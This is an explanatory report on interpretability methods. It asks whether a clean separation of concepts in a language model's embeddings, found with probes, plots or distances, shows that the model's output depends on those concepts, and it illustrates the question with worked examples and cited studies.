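# Does Separability of Concepts in an Embedding Space Mean That a Model's Behaviour Depends on Them?

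## What do "separable" and "depends on" mean?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. The network represents the text internally as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. Words with related meanings tend to have related vectors, so the vectors for a few dozen fruits and a few dozen tools will often lie on either side of a clear gap. Whether such a gap means that the network uses the concept "fruit" to produce its output is a long-running question in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. In this report, "separable" means that the vectors for different concepts lie in distinct regions, as the fruits and tools do here. Whether the output "depends on" a concept is a question of how the output would change, if at all, if the vectors lay somewhere else.

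### From a word to a vector and back

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's models, splits "corkscrew" into "c", "orks" and "crew". Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in a table called the embedding matrix, and that row is the vector the network starts from. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

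When a word has several tokens, researchers have to choose which token's vector stands for it. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) uses the last one, so the vector for "crew" stands for "corkscrew". Researchers also have to choose a layer. At layer 0, a token has the same vector in every text. At higher layers, the vector also reflects the preceding words, so "bank" has a different vector after "river" than after "savings". A representation, or embedding, is the vector that stands for a word or text at a given layer of the network.

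The layers add to this vector; they do not replace it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the process in terms of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer makes two additions to it. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward block then transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving aside a rescaling step,

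new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output.

The vector after the last layer is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, even if no later computation uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "leftover" information.

To get back to words, the network compares the final vector with one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. Write h for the final vector and u(a) for the fixed vector of token a. The score of a, known as its logit, is the dot product h · u(a), and a function named softmax turns all the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Only the vector at the last position of the text counts for the next token. If the choice is between two answers a and b, what matters is the difference

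logit(a) − logit(b) = h · (u(a) − u(b)).

So which of two given answers scores higher depends only on where the final vector lies along one direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. Two final vectors can be far apart and still give the same result if the difference between them is at right angles to that direction.

### Fruits and tools

A concept word set is a list of words chosen to stand for one concept. Take apple, pear and plum for fruits, and hammer, saw and drill for tools, and suppose for the sake of illustration that each vector has only two numbers:

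| Fruits | Vector | Tools | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | (2, 1) | hammer | (−2, 2) |
| pear | (3, 3) | saw | (−3, 3) |
| plum | (4, 2) | drill | (−4, 1) |

These words form clusters because every fruit is nearer to the other fruits than to any tool, and likewise for the tools. They are also linearly separable, meaning that a straight line can have all the fruits on one side and all the tools on the other. Here, the line where the first number is zero does this. In more dimensions the line becomes a flat boundary, the set of points x for which w · x + b = 0, where w is a direction and b a constant. The mean difference, the vector from the average tool to the average fruit, is (6, 0), which in this example is perpendicular to the boundary.

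Sets can be separable without forming clusters. If each item's second number is multiplied by 100, the same line still separates the sets perfectly, but pear is now 6 units from saw and about 100 from the nearest fruit. A plot or a distance score might then suggest that the network does not distinguish the two sets, even though a flat boundary separates them.

Nobody can find the boundary by eye in thousands of dimensions, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that learns w and b from labelled examples of the frozen network's vectors. They then test the probe on words that were not in its training examples, such as cherry and chisel. The concept's decodability is how well the probe classifies these new words. The test words must be new because a probe can score highly on its training words by memorising word identities. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language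 Modeling Loss* (2026) repeats this warning.

Probes can also be used on full sentences. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the example of a probe that labels each word in "The cat meows for dinner" as a determiner, noun, verb and so on. Probes can also be nonlinear, although a very flexible probe may work out the answer itself from whatever input it gets. One argument for linear probes is that a network that sorts inputs into classes must make those classes linearly separable by its last layer, since the final step is linear. This argument is sound for the classes the network outputs, but it gives no reason to expect a flat boundary between fruits and tools at layer 12 of a model that predicts the next token.

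It is possible to be exact about what a successful probe establishes. Let Z be the label (fruit or tool) and h the vector. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

the uncertainty about the label before one sees the vector minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that a probe's expected loss (its cross-entropy) can never be lower than the second term. A good probe therefore puts a floor under the information. With equal numbers of fruits and tools, H(Z) is one bit, so an expected loss of 0.2 bits guarantees that the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits about the label. The model's output appears nowhere in this calculation.

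### Changing the concept and watching the output

To define dependence, most of the literature borrows a definition of cause from the philosophy of science. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) states that X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, with all other variables held fixed. Applied to a network, this means the output depends on a concept if changing the concept's value in the representation, with everything else held fixed, would change the output.

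Suppose the prompt is "She wiped the hammer and put it back in the", and the model gives "toolbox" a higher logit than "bowl". We could pause the run at some layer, move the vector for "hammer" from (−2, 2) to (2, 2), which is on the fruit side, and let the run continue. If the logit for "bowl" rises relative to the logit for "toolbox", the output depends on the fruit–tool distinction at that layer. If the logits don't change, the output doesn't depend on it, or at least not through that vector.

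Researchers edit the network's internal vectors because replacing "hammer" with "pear" in the input, though simpler, changes everything about the word at once, including its spelling, its frequency and what people do with it. A change in the output could then not be attributed to the concept. Researchers may remove what a probe could use to find the concept (erasure), add a chosen direction to the vector (steering), or copy a vector from one run into another (activation patching). Millière and Buckner illustrate activation patching with a model that completes sentences about capitals. One runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores its internal vectors, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" with one stored vector in place of the model's own. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, the stored vector held something the answer depends on, but the test does not identify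 what, because it copies the whole vector and not a single concept.

A good probe doesn't show that a model uses the concept it detects. The same paper compares the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. The right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would say that the pond represents the word. This comparison perhaps understates the case for neural networks. Nothing in a pond takes ripples as input, while a network's later layers take in the earlier vectors and have been trained to process them, so a successful probe probably does make use more likely.

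Harding turns this into a test. A system uses the information a vector carries about a property if the system performs worse when one reduces the information its later layers decode about that property and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. Reducing that information is difficult because no one knows how the later layers decode "fruit". Harding therefore proposes reducing the information available to every plausible stand-in for those layers, meaning every successful probe that meets criteria such as being linear and no larger than necessary. Leaving the rest of the vector unchanged is also difficult because fruits are edible and mostly sweet, and an edit aimed at one of these properties can easily disturb another.

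### Three claims that often pass for one

Saying that a model "encodes" or "represents" a concept may mean that the concept can be read from the representation, that later layers could use it, or that later layers do use it. A probe directly tests only the first claim. It can use any direction that works, whereas the later layers have fixed weights and respond to some directions much more than to others. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives an example from early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available model. A probe could tell from the model's vectors whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural before the model's choice of verb reflected it. The vectors separated the two cases, but along a direction that the output step did not yet respond to.

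Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, measured how many layers separate the first claim from the second. They gave Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a model for programming, short Python programs whose answer was a single digit. At each layer they trained a probe to find the answer. They also copied the vector from that layer into a second run, where the prompt contained the question but not the program, and let the remaining layers finish. If those layers produced the right digit, the answer was in a form they could use. On average, this happened 10.7 layers after the probe first succeeded, about 38% of the model's depth, and across sixteen models the gap ranged from 24% to 42%. These averages probably overstate the probe's lead somewhat, because a layer passed the copying test only if the probe was also right there. The gap could therefore never be negative, although the probe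 succeeded at an earlier layer or the same one in only 74.2% of the programs.

The second claim also does not imply the third. In 47.5% of the programs with four steps of arithmetic, both tests gave the right digit at some layer, but the model then output a wrong one. Even a right final answer would not have proved that the model used the digit found at that layer, since it might have reached the answer another way.

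The distinctions matter because people use probes to detect something in a model, to explain its output, or to change that output. Barez and colleagues argue that detection needs only the first claim. Explaining the output needs the third, and changing it needs proof that the edit itself moves the output in the intended way.

### How much, and where

Dependence is a matter of degree. Moving "hammer" to the fruit side might change a logit slightly or reverse every answer. Dependence also varies with what one counts as the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example in which the logits depend entirely on a label but the model's answer does not depend on it. Let the label Z be 0 or 1, and let the two logits be 0 and Z − 2. The second logit is then −2 or −1, which reveals the label exactly, but it is always lower than the first, so the model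 gives the same answer for both labels.

There are several ways to measure the degree of dependence. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) defines a ratio as the information the model's decision carries about the correct value, divided by the information its internal state carries. If the state carries 0.8 bits and the decision carries 0.2, the ratio is 0.25. This is a useful summary of how much of the information reaches the decision, but it involves no intervention, and it can overstate or understate dependence. A decision may correlate with "fruit" only because it depends on "edible". A decision that combines two concepts may also carry almost no information about either one alone, though it depends on both. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a measure based on interventions, which tests a hypothesis about what an internal variable does by swapping the variable's value between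 pairs of inputs and counting how often the network's output changes as predicted.

Any such number is specific to a task. Whether a thing is a fruit or a tool matters for where someone will put it away, but hardly matters for how many letters its name has. Harding accordingly ties representation to a task, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) contains the objection that this makes claims about what a model represents less general and so less explanatory. That may be a drawback for a theory of representation, but it seems harmless for dependence, because behaviour is always behaviour on some task.

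Dependence is also specific to a place in the network. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer transformers to close nested brackets correctly. A probe could estimate from the residual stream how deeply nested each position was (the correlation with the true depth was 0.67 on the harder versions of the task), but removing the directions the probe used did not reduce accuracy. Masking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 for a link chosen at random. When the researchers intervened on the vectors from which attention computes its links, they found that the probe's directions did help to determine where the links went. An edit made after a computation has already used a concept will not show that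 the computation depended on it.

Dependence also varies with the inputs. In "She peeled the pear and put it in the", the verb already indicates food, so changing the vector for "pear" may have little effect on the model's answer. With "washed" instead of "peeled", the same edit could determine the answer. A complete statement of dependence therefore specifies the task, the layer, the inputs and the size of the effect.

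## What does a clean separation of two word sets show?

Suppose a researcher looks up the vectors for 50 names of fruits and 50 names of tools in the smallest version of GPT-2, where each vector has 768 numbers, and finds that a flat boundary separates all the fruits from all the tools. On its own, this result shows almost nothing about the model. If the researcher had sorted the same 100 words into two sets by tossing a coin, a flat boundary would have separated those sets perfectly too.

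### Why any two sets of 50 words are separable

A boundary w · x + b = 0 in this space has 769 adjustable numbers, 768 in w and one in b. It separates the words if w · x + b equals 1 for every word in one set and −1 for every word in the other. That gives 100 linear equations in 769 unknowns, which have a solution however the words are divided between the two sets, as long as no word's vector is an exact weighted sum of the others.

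Cover's theorem, which takes its name from a 1965 paper by Thomas Cover, gives the exact count for any number of points. (The geometry is older: Cover and Efron trace it to Steiner in 1826 and to Schläfli.) There are 2^N ways to give N points one of two labels each. If the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line, the number of labellings that a flat boundary in d dimensions can separate is

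2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

The proof, which Orhan (2014) explains in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adds one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the existing points produces two new ones if one of its separating boundaries can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift of that boundary can put the new point on either side. Otherwise it produces only one. The count therefore grows by the number of labellings of the existing points that a boundary through the new point can separate. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so this number is the count for N points in d − 1 dimensions. Repeating the step gives the sum above.

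For four points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. If the points are the corners of a square, the two inseparable labellings put one pair of opposite corners in one set and the other pair in the other. When N is at most d + 1, the sum includes every possible term, so the formula counts all 2^N labellings as separable. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can therefore separate any labelling of up to 769 words, including all of the roughly 10^29 ways to split 100 words into two sets of 50. Even with 1,538 words, it could separate half of all labellings.

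By the same count, a perfect boundary implies little about other words. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calls a new point ambiguous if one perfect boundary puts it in the first set and another puts it in the second. Adding "cherry" to the 100 words makes 101, still far below 769, so some boundaries that classify all 100 correctly put "cherry" with the fruits and others put it with the tools. Cover's analysis deliberately leaves out two things that help in practice: real examples cluster by category, and training methods tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap. Only a test on new words can show whether they help enough.

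### Plots and average distances

A plot of the training words can be just as misleading. Suppose we have 100 points whose 768 coordinates are independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and we label 50 of them fruits and 50 tools. The two groups' averages differ slightly in each coordinate by chance, and over 768 coordinates the expected squared distance between them is 768 × (1/50 + 1/50) ≈ 31, a distance of about 5.5. If we plot each point by its position along the mean difference, we see two clouds with centres 5.5 apart, each with a standard deviation of about 1. Fewer than 1 point in 300 lies on the wrong side of the midpoint. Most people would take this for a strong result, although the labels are arbitrary.

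The gap appears because each point was included in the average of its own set. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, notes that this inflates scores even for random vectors, and recomputes each average to exclude the text being scored. This correction removes the gap in the random example.

Principal component analysis (PCA), the usual way to plot thousands of dimensions in two or three, ignores the labels, so it cannot produce a false gap in this way. But it can hide a real gap, because it keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most, and these may be unrelated to the concept. In the fruit and tool example, the second number becomes such a direction once it is 100 times larger.

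In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) used PCA plots and average distances to ask whether models separate some concepts better than others. They took 100 sentences for each concept and averaged the last layer's vectors over each sentence. Their separability ratio divides the distance between sentences of different classes by the average distance within a class, so 1 means no separation. In GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available model from OpenAI, the ratio was 1.406 for computer science against Shakespeare, 1.358 for information security against the theory of computation, and 1.012 for hate speech against other tweets. They concluded that separation broadly follows how distinct people find the concepts.

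The evidence for a gradual decline is weaker than this suggests. In BERT-large, an older Google model, the ratio rose from 1.487 for the first pair to 1.505 for the second, then fell to 1.012 for hate speech. Some of the large gap may also be due to genre. The academic sentences came from Wikipedia and other public sources, and a line of Shakespeare differs from a definition of time complexity in much more than subject. The tweets all came from one collection about the 2020 US election, which the researchers chose so that style and platform would not distinguish the classes.

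A flat boundary almost certainly separates the hate-speech vectors perfectly, despite the ratio of 1.012. There were 200 tweets, in spaces of 2,880 and 1,024 dimensions, and by Cover's count almost any division of so few points in so many dimensions is separable. Ponde and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of separation in their sense doesn't rule out classification. Average distances, which word-association tests also use, can hide a real boundary for the same reason that PCA can.

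### What new words add

Testing a probe on words it has not seen deals with Cover's problem directly. Suppose the researcher keeps back ten fruits and ten tools, and the probe gets 17 of the 20 right. A probe that guessed would do this well or better with probability

(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2^20 ≈ 0.0013,

where the four numbers count the ways to get exactly 17, 18, 19 and 20 right. Guessing is then a poor explanation.

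A researcher who tries 33 sets of vectors (the input embedding and 32 layers, say) and reports the best result has up to a 4% chance of getting 17 or more words right by luck in at least one of them. The calculation also treats the words as independent, which "cherry" and "cherries" are not. And 20 words are too few to measure the probe's accuracy precisely. With 17 right, a 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 62% to 97%.

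Still, a result like this would show that the vectors carry something that fruits tend to share and tools tend to lack. But fruits and tools differ in many ways. Many tool names end in "-er", and if the last token stands for the word, the probe may be detecting that ending. One list may contain more common words than the other. If the vectors come from words in sentences, the fruits may come from recipes and the tools from manuals, so the probe may be detecting the topic. One list may use plurals or capital letters. New words drawn from the same lists will share these differences, so high accuracy on held-out words does not rule out any of these explanations.

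### Memorised words

Many probing experiments use running text, where the same words appear in both the training and test sentences. A probe can then score well by recognising each word and recalling its usual label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model, with probes that assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words, because the tags are unrelated to grammar. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

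A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The more flexible probe's accuracy was almost no evidence about grammar, since it did nearly as well on the random tags. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

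Later work disputed what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unnatural, because a word such as "love" must always have the same tag, and the best possible solver is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that works by prompting the model. This probe scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that the representations themselves may help with random tags, so control accuracy is not due to the probe alone.

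Subtracting one score from the other can also mislead. Jin and Rinard (2024) prove in *Latent Causal Probing* that a gap between real and alternative labels reflects something the model learned if the alternative labels are at least as easy to predict as the real ones. Random tags are harder to predict because the probe must memorise each one separately, so part of the 26 points may reflect only the difficulty of the control. For the fruit and tool lists, the control task is useless once the test words are new, because no probe could predict a random label for "cherry" from the random labels of "apple" and "pear". The control score will be near 50% however flexible the probe is.

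### Did the network's layers create the separation?

Another check is to train the same probe on the input embedding, before any layer has run. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, did this with Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. The probe distinguished positive adjectives from negative ones in fixed sentence templates. It was trained on 144 prompts and tested on 48, and none of the test adjectives occurred in training. Its accuracy was 100% at layer 0 and stayed at or near 100% through all 26 layers. "Glorious" and "wonderful" already have similar vectors in the embedding matrix, so the probe could classify new adjectives from word meaning alone.

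Leung then changed the label to the sentiment of the whole phrase, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Accuracy was exactly 50% at layer 0, 88% at layer 5 and 100% at layer 8.

The probe fails at layer 0 for the same reason that no straight line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair. The probe used the average of the vectors in the prompt, and at layer 0, adding "not" shifts that average in much the same way whatever the adjective is. A linear score therefore moves in the same direction for "wonderful" and "terrible", but it should fall for one and rise for the other. Some layer has to combine the two words before a flat boundary can separate the classes, so the second experiment, unlike the first, is evidence that the layers computed something.

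A concept that is already separable at layer 0 may still be important to the model. The embedding matrix is learned during training, and every later layer can use what it contains. The baseline only shows where the separation came from.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained one serves a similar purpose. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word vectors through a network with random weights. A linear probe on the output tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. The accuracies were almost the same, but selectivity was 20.6 for the random network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, which suggests that the probe depended more on word identity in the random network. The random network fell much further behind on a harder task, finding which word each word depends on grammatically. A simple probe scored 79.9% on the random network, compared with 89.7%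 and 84.5% on ELMo's two layers. The next section covers a more demanding comparison, which uses a model trained on a task where the property could not help.

### Probes that are equally accurate but respond to different things

None of these baselines shows whether the probe responds to the concept or to something correlated with it. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls such a correlated attribute a nuisance and argues that accuracy cannot show whether a probe responds to it. Let T be 1 for fruits and 0 for tools, and let N be 1 for common words and 0 for rare ones. Suppose one probe's score is T and another's is T + 0.5N. The second probe gives 1.5 for common fruits, 1 for rare fruits, 0.5 for common tools and 0 for rare tools. Both probes rank every fruit above every tool, so both are perfectly accurate, but the second also responds to how common the word is.

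Klein tested how much this matters in two openly available models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each of four settings, the training texts were chosen so that the target and the nuisance agreed 90% of the time. Klein then fitted 70 standard linear probes, covering seven depths and several fitting methods, and applied them to pairs of texts that differed only in the nuisance. For example, an edit might change what a restaurant review said about the food but not the service, or change the gender of the person in a biography. The table gives the average shift in the probe's score as a share of the gap between the two target classes. It covers only probes statistically equivalent to the most accurate one.

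| Target of the probe | What the edit changed | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative product review | First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Negation words | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

In Qwen, the output of even the best of these "service" probes moved more than halfway to the other class when only the food changed. More accurate probes were not consistently less sensitive to such irrelevant changes. Among the competitive probes, the rank correlation between accuracy and this sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending on the setting.

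The third row of the table is probably the most instructive. First-person wording is about equally common in positive and negative product reviews, so the probe's reliance on it must come from how Klein selected the training texts. When the training texts had no correlation between target and nuisance, the average shift fell to within 0.08 of zero in every setting except the restaurant reviews, where it was still up to 0.28 for Qwen. Someone also has to select the words in a list of 50 fruits and 50 tools, and can easily introduce a correlation by accident.

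Klein also found a remedy, which is to choose the probe that does best on texts where the target and the nuisance disagree. For the word lists, this would mean testing on rare fruits and common tools. In the three settings where the problem was substantial, this choice reduced the shift by 0.02 to 0.15 and lowered accuracy by at most 0.012 on average, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The size of the effect is less certain for the restaurant reviews than for the biographies. Two language models judged whether each edit had changed only the nuisance, and they accepted 93% of the biography edits but 41% of the 210 food edits. The remedy also requires the researcher to think of the nuisance in advance. Klein measured what a probe's score responds to in the text, which doesn't show what the model itself does with either attribute.

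### When counting words works better than the model

Leaving the model out is one way to test whether vocabulary could explain a separation. Gangloff did so for 136 mathematical concepts, such as "ring" and "metric space". A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept. It was told not to name the concept, but 38% of the texts did. For each concept, Gangloff subtracted the average vector over all concepts from the average vector of that concept's texts, and scored every text by its projection on the resulting direction. The measure of separation was the AUC, the probability that a random text about the concept scores higher than a random text about something else. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

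The comparison used the same procedure with word statistics in place of the model's vectors. These record how often each word or pair of neighbouring words occurs in a text, with more weight on those that are rare in other texts, compressed to 512 numbers. They ignore almost all word order and involve no neural network. Their AUC was 0.98. The four language models, all with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, did worse at every layer:

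| Vectors | Last token of the text | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | 0.49–0.50 | 0.90–0.91 |
| From a quarter of the depth to the second-to-last layer | 0.72–0.79 | 0.95–0.97 |

In the last-token column, separation starts at chance, presumably because most texts end in a full stop, which has the same input embedding everywhere. It then rises well above chance through the layers. In the average column, most of the separation is present before the first layer. A researcher who used only the last token could have concluded that the network created a distinction that was already present in the choice of words.

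The comparison slightly favours the word statistics, since Gangloff derived the weights and the 512 dimensions from the same texts that were to be separated. It also does not show that the layers contain only vocabulary. Among texts with roughly equal word-statistics scores, the layers still separated the concepts with an AUC of 0.76–0.80 when averaged over tokens. But the word statistics reached 0.86 within the same groups, so the groups were too coarse to hold vocabulary constant, and vocabulary may still account for some of the layers' separation.

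Gangloff got the opposite result on a different task, training a probe to tell from the model's vectors whether a statement of the form "x is a c" was true, where x was a mathematical object and c a type of structure. The difficult cases were near misses, such as "the symmetric group S₃ is an abelian group", which is false because the order of multiplication in S₃ matters. The probe was trained without any statements about the structure it was tested on. Its AUC on true statements and near misses was about 0.85 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.98 for a 32-billion-parameter one. The same probe trained on word counts scored 0.20, and only 0.58 in an easier version that held back an object instead of a structure. Vocabulary cannot explain this separation, because whether a statement is true depends on how the object and the structure are related, and the probe had to judge this for a new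 structure.

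## Why can a model ignore a concept that its embeddings separate?

A model could ignore whether a word is a fruit even if a probe for "fruit" passes every test described so far. Suppose the probe classifies new words correctly, its score does not depend on how common a word is, and it fails at layer 0, so the network's layers must have created the separation. Tests of separation involve only the vectors, but the model's output also depends on the weights that process them afterwards.

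### One encoder, two readouts

We can split a network at the layer where the researcher collects the vectors. The part before the split, the encoder, turns an input into a vector h. The part after it, the readout, turns h into an output y. One encoder can feed many different readouts.

Suppose readout A outputs the first number of each of the six vectors in the fruit and tool example, and readout B outputs the second. A gives 2, 3 and 4 for the fruits and −2, −3 and −4 for the tools. B gives 1, 3 and 2 for the fruits and 2, 3 and 1 for the tools. If we move "hammer" from (−2, 2) to (2, 2), A's output changes from −2 to 2, while B's stays at 2. A's output depends on the fruit–tool distinction, but B's does not.

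Both networks have the same vectors, so any measurement of the vectors alone, such as a plot, a distance or a probe's accuracy, is the same for both. A better probe or a longer word list would not distinguish them.

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed how loosely hidden vectors and outputs constrain each other in networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step. Such a network has hidden vectors h = W₁x and outputs y = W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The two changes cancel, so every output stays the same, but the hidden vectors become Qh. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that the task does not need, provided the readout gives them zero weight or cancels them out. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange a network's hidden vectors in the shape of an elephant. They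 did something similar with a nonlinear network that recognised handwritten digits, without changing its predicted labels on the training set.

Their simplest construction adds a hidden unit that responds to any chosen property and sets the unit's outgoing weights to zero. A probe can then read the property from the hidden layer, but the unit has no effect on the output.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) derives that similar representations guarantee similar function, where "function" means what a newly trained readout could extract from the vectors. Identical vectors give any new readout the same information, but this does not establish how the network's own readout uses it. The result is therefore compatible with a model ignoring a concept that its embeddings separate.

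Readouts can also differ in form. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) describes an experiment that tested readouts from a fixed image encoder on matching colours to shapes in a cluttered picture. A readout that first selected the relevant patches could do this, while one that averaged all the patches did poorly. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

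### How far a small step moves the output

A readout can also respond to a concept slightly. Write the readout as a function, y = g(h), and move h by a small step of size a along a direction v of length 1. The gradient ∇g(h) lists the rate at which y changes as each number in h changes. By the chain rule, the rate of change along v is the sum of these rates, each multiplied by the matching number in v. For a small step,

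g(h + av) ≈ g(h) + a × (∇g(h) · v).

The gradient is (1, 0) for readout A and (0, 1) for readout B. A step of size a along the mean-difference direction, v = (1, 0), therefore changes A's output by a and leaves B's unchanged. With a third readout, y = 0.1h₁ + h₂, the same step changes the output by 0.1a.

Now compare this with a standard measure of separation along v:

separation = |v · (average fruit − average tool)| / (standard deviation within a class along v).

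For the six words, the separation is 6/1 = 6. The formula uses the averages and spreads of the vectors, but not g. Probe accuracy doesn't use g either, only the vectors and their labels. A concept can therefore have a separation of 6 or 600 and a gradient of zero. For the same reason, the best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing the output.

At the last layer of a language model, the gradient of the difference between two logits is u(a) − u(b) for every input. At earlier layers, the gradient varies with the input because the remaining layers are nonlinear.

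A zero gradient at one point does not prove that the output is independent of the concept. Suppose y is 0 when the first number is below 1, and equals the first number minus 1 otherwise. If the first number for "hammer" is −2, changing it slightly leaves y at 0, but changing it to 2 raises y to 1. To find the effect of a large change, we have to add up the gradient along the whole path or, more simply, run the readout on the edited vector.

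### Four small networks

Researchers can easily draw the wrong conclusion from such edits, or from correlations, even when the network is tiny. In the four networks below, the state is (s, c), where each number is +1 or −1 equally often. The researcher is interested in c, which a probe can read perfectly in all four.

**The model ignores c.** Let y = 2s, with s and c unrelated. Here s might be whether a noun is plural, c whether it is a fruit, and y the choice between "are" and "is". The gradient of y with respect to (s, c) is (2, 0), so changing c does not change y.

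**c correlated with s.** Keep y = 2s, but suppose c agrees with s on 90% of inputs, perhaps because the texts mostly mention fruits in the plural and tools in the singular. The average output is now 1.6 for fruits and −1.6 for tools, and c predicts the sign of y 90% of the time. The output carries 0.53 bits of information about c, out of a possible 1. Flipping c alone still doesn't change y, but the mean difference between fruits and tools is now (1.6, 2), so adding it to a vector also raises s by 1.6, and therefore y by 3.2. A researcher who steers along the mean difference could easily mistake this for evidence that the network uses c.

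**Two copies of c.** Let the state be (s, c₁, c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are always equal, and let y = s + c₂. If the probe reads c₁, an edit to c₁ has no effect, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the output does not depend on the concept. Transformers often hold several copies, because attention carries information from one position to others. Once a later position has received the information that "hammer" is a tool, editing the vector at "hammer" may come too late. (Later layers can also compensate for an edit, which looks much the same from outside.)

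A model's output can depend on a concept whose average effect is zero. Suppose the output is y = s × c, where s and c are unrelated and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Changing c from −1 to 1 raises y by 2 when s is 1 and lowers it by 2 when s is −1. These effects cancel on average, but flipping c always reverses the sign of y. Negation works roughly like this, because "not" reverses the effect of replacing "terrible" with "wonderful".

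| Network | Correlation of c with y | Average change in y when c goes from −1 to 1 | Outputs that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| c ignored | 0 | 0 | None |
| c correlated with s | 0.8 | 0 | None |
| Two copies, editing c₁ only | 0.71 | 0 | None |
| Two copies, editing both | 0.71 | 2 | All |
| Product | 0 | 0 | All |

The network that ignores c and the one that multiplies by it differ only in the last column. To distinguish them, a researcher has to take the size of the effect on each input before averaging. That gives 0 for the first network and 2 for the second.

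### Sentence encoders with no use for tense

There is no formula for y in a large network, but researchers can choose training data that makes a concept useless for the task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) did this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using networks that predate today's language models. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From about 393,000 sentence pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. A network trained on these pairs gains nothing from representing tense, because tense never varies. For comparison, they trained the same networks on an equal number of pairs from the full set. They repeated the experiment with pairs in which every subject was singular, and again with pairs in which every object was singular.

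They then froze each network and trained a probe with one hidden layer to read the property from its sentence vectors. The words that carried the property in the probe's test sentences did not occur in that role in its training sentences, so memorising words could not help. These are the results for a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its internal vectors (a BiLSTM):

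| Property | Probe accuracy, property constant in training | Probe accuracy, property varied in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.79% | 82.93% |
| Number of the subject | 78.81% | 79.53% |
| Number of the object | 75.48% | 76.11% |

Guessing would give 50%. Across four kinds of network and three properties, the probe did worse in ten of the twelve cases when the property had been constant, but never by more than 2.7 points.

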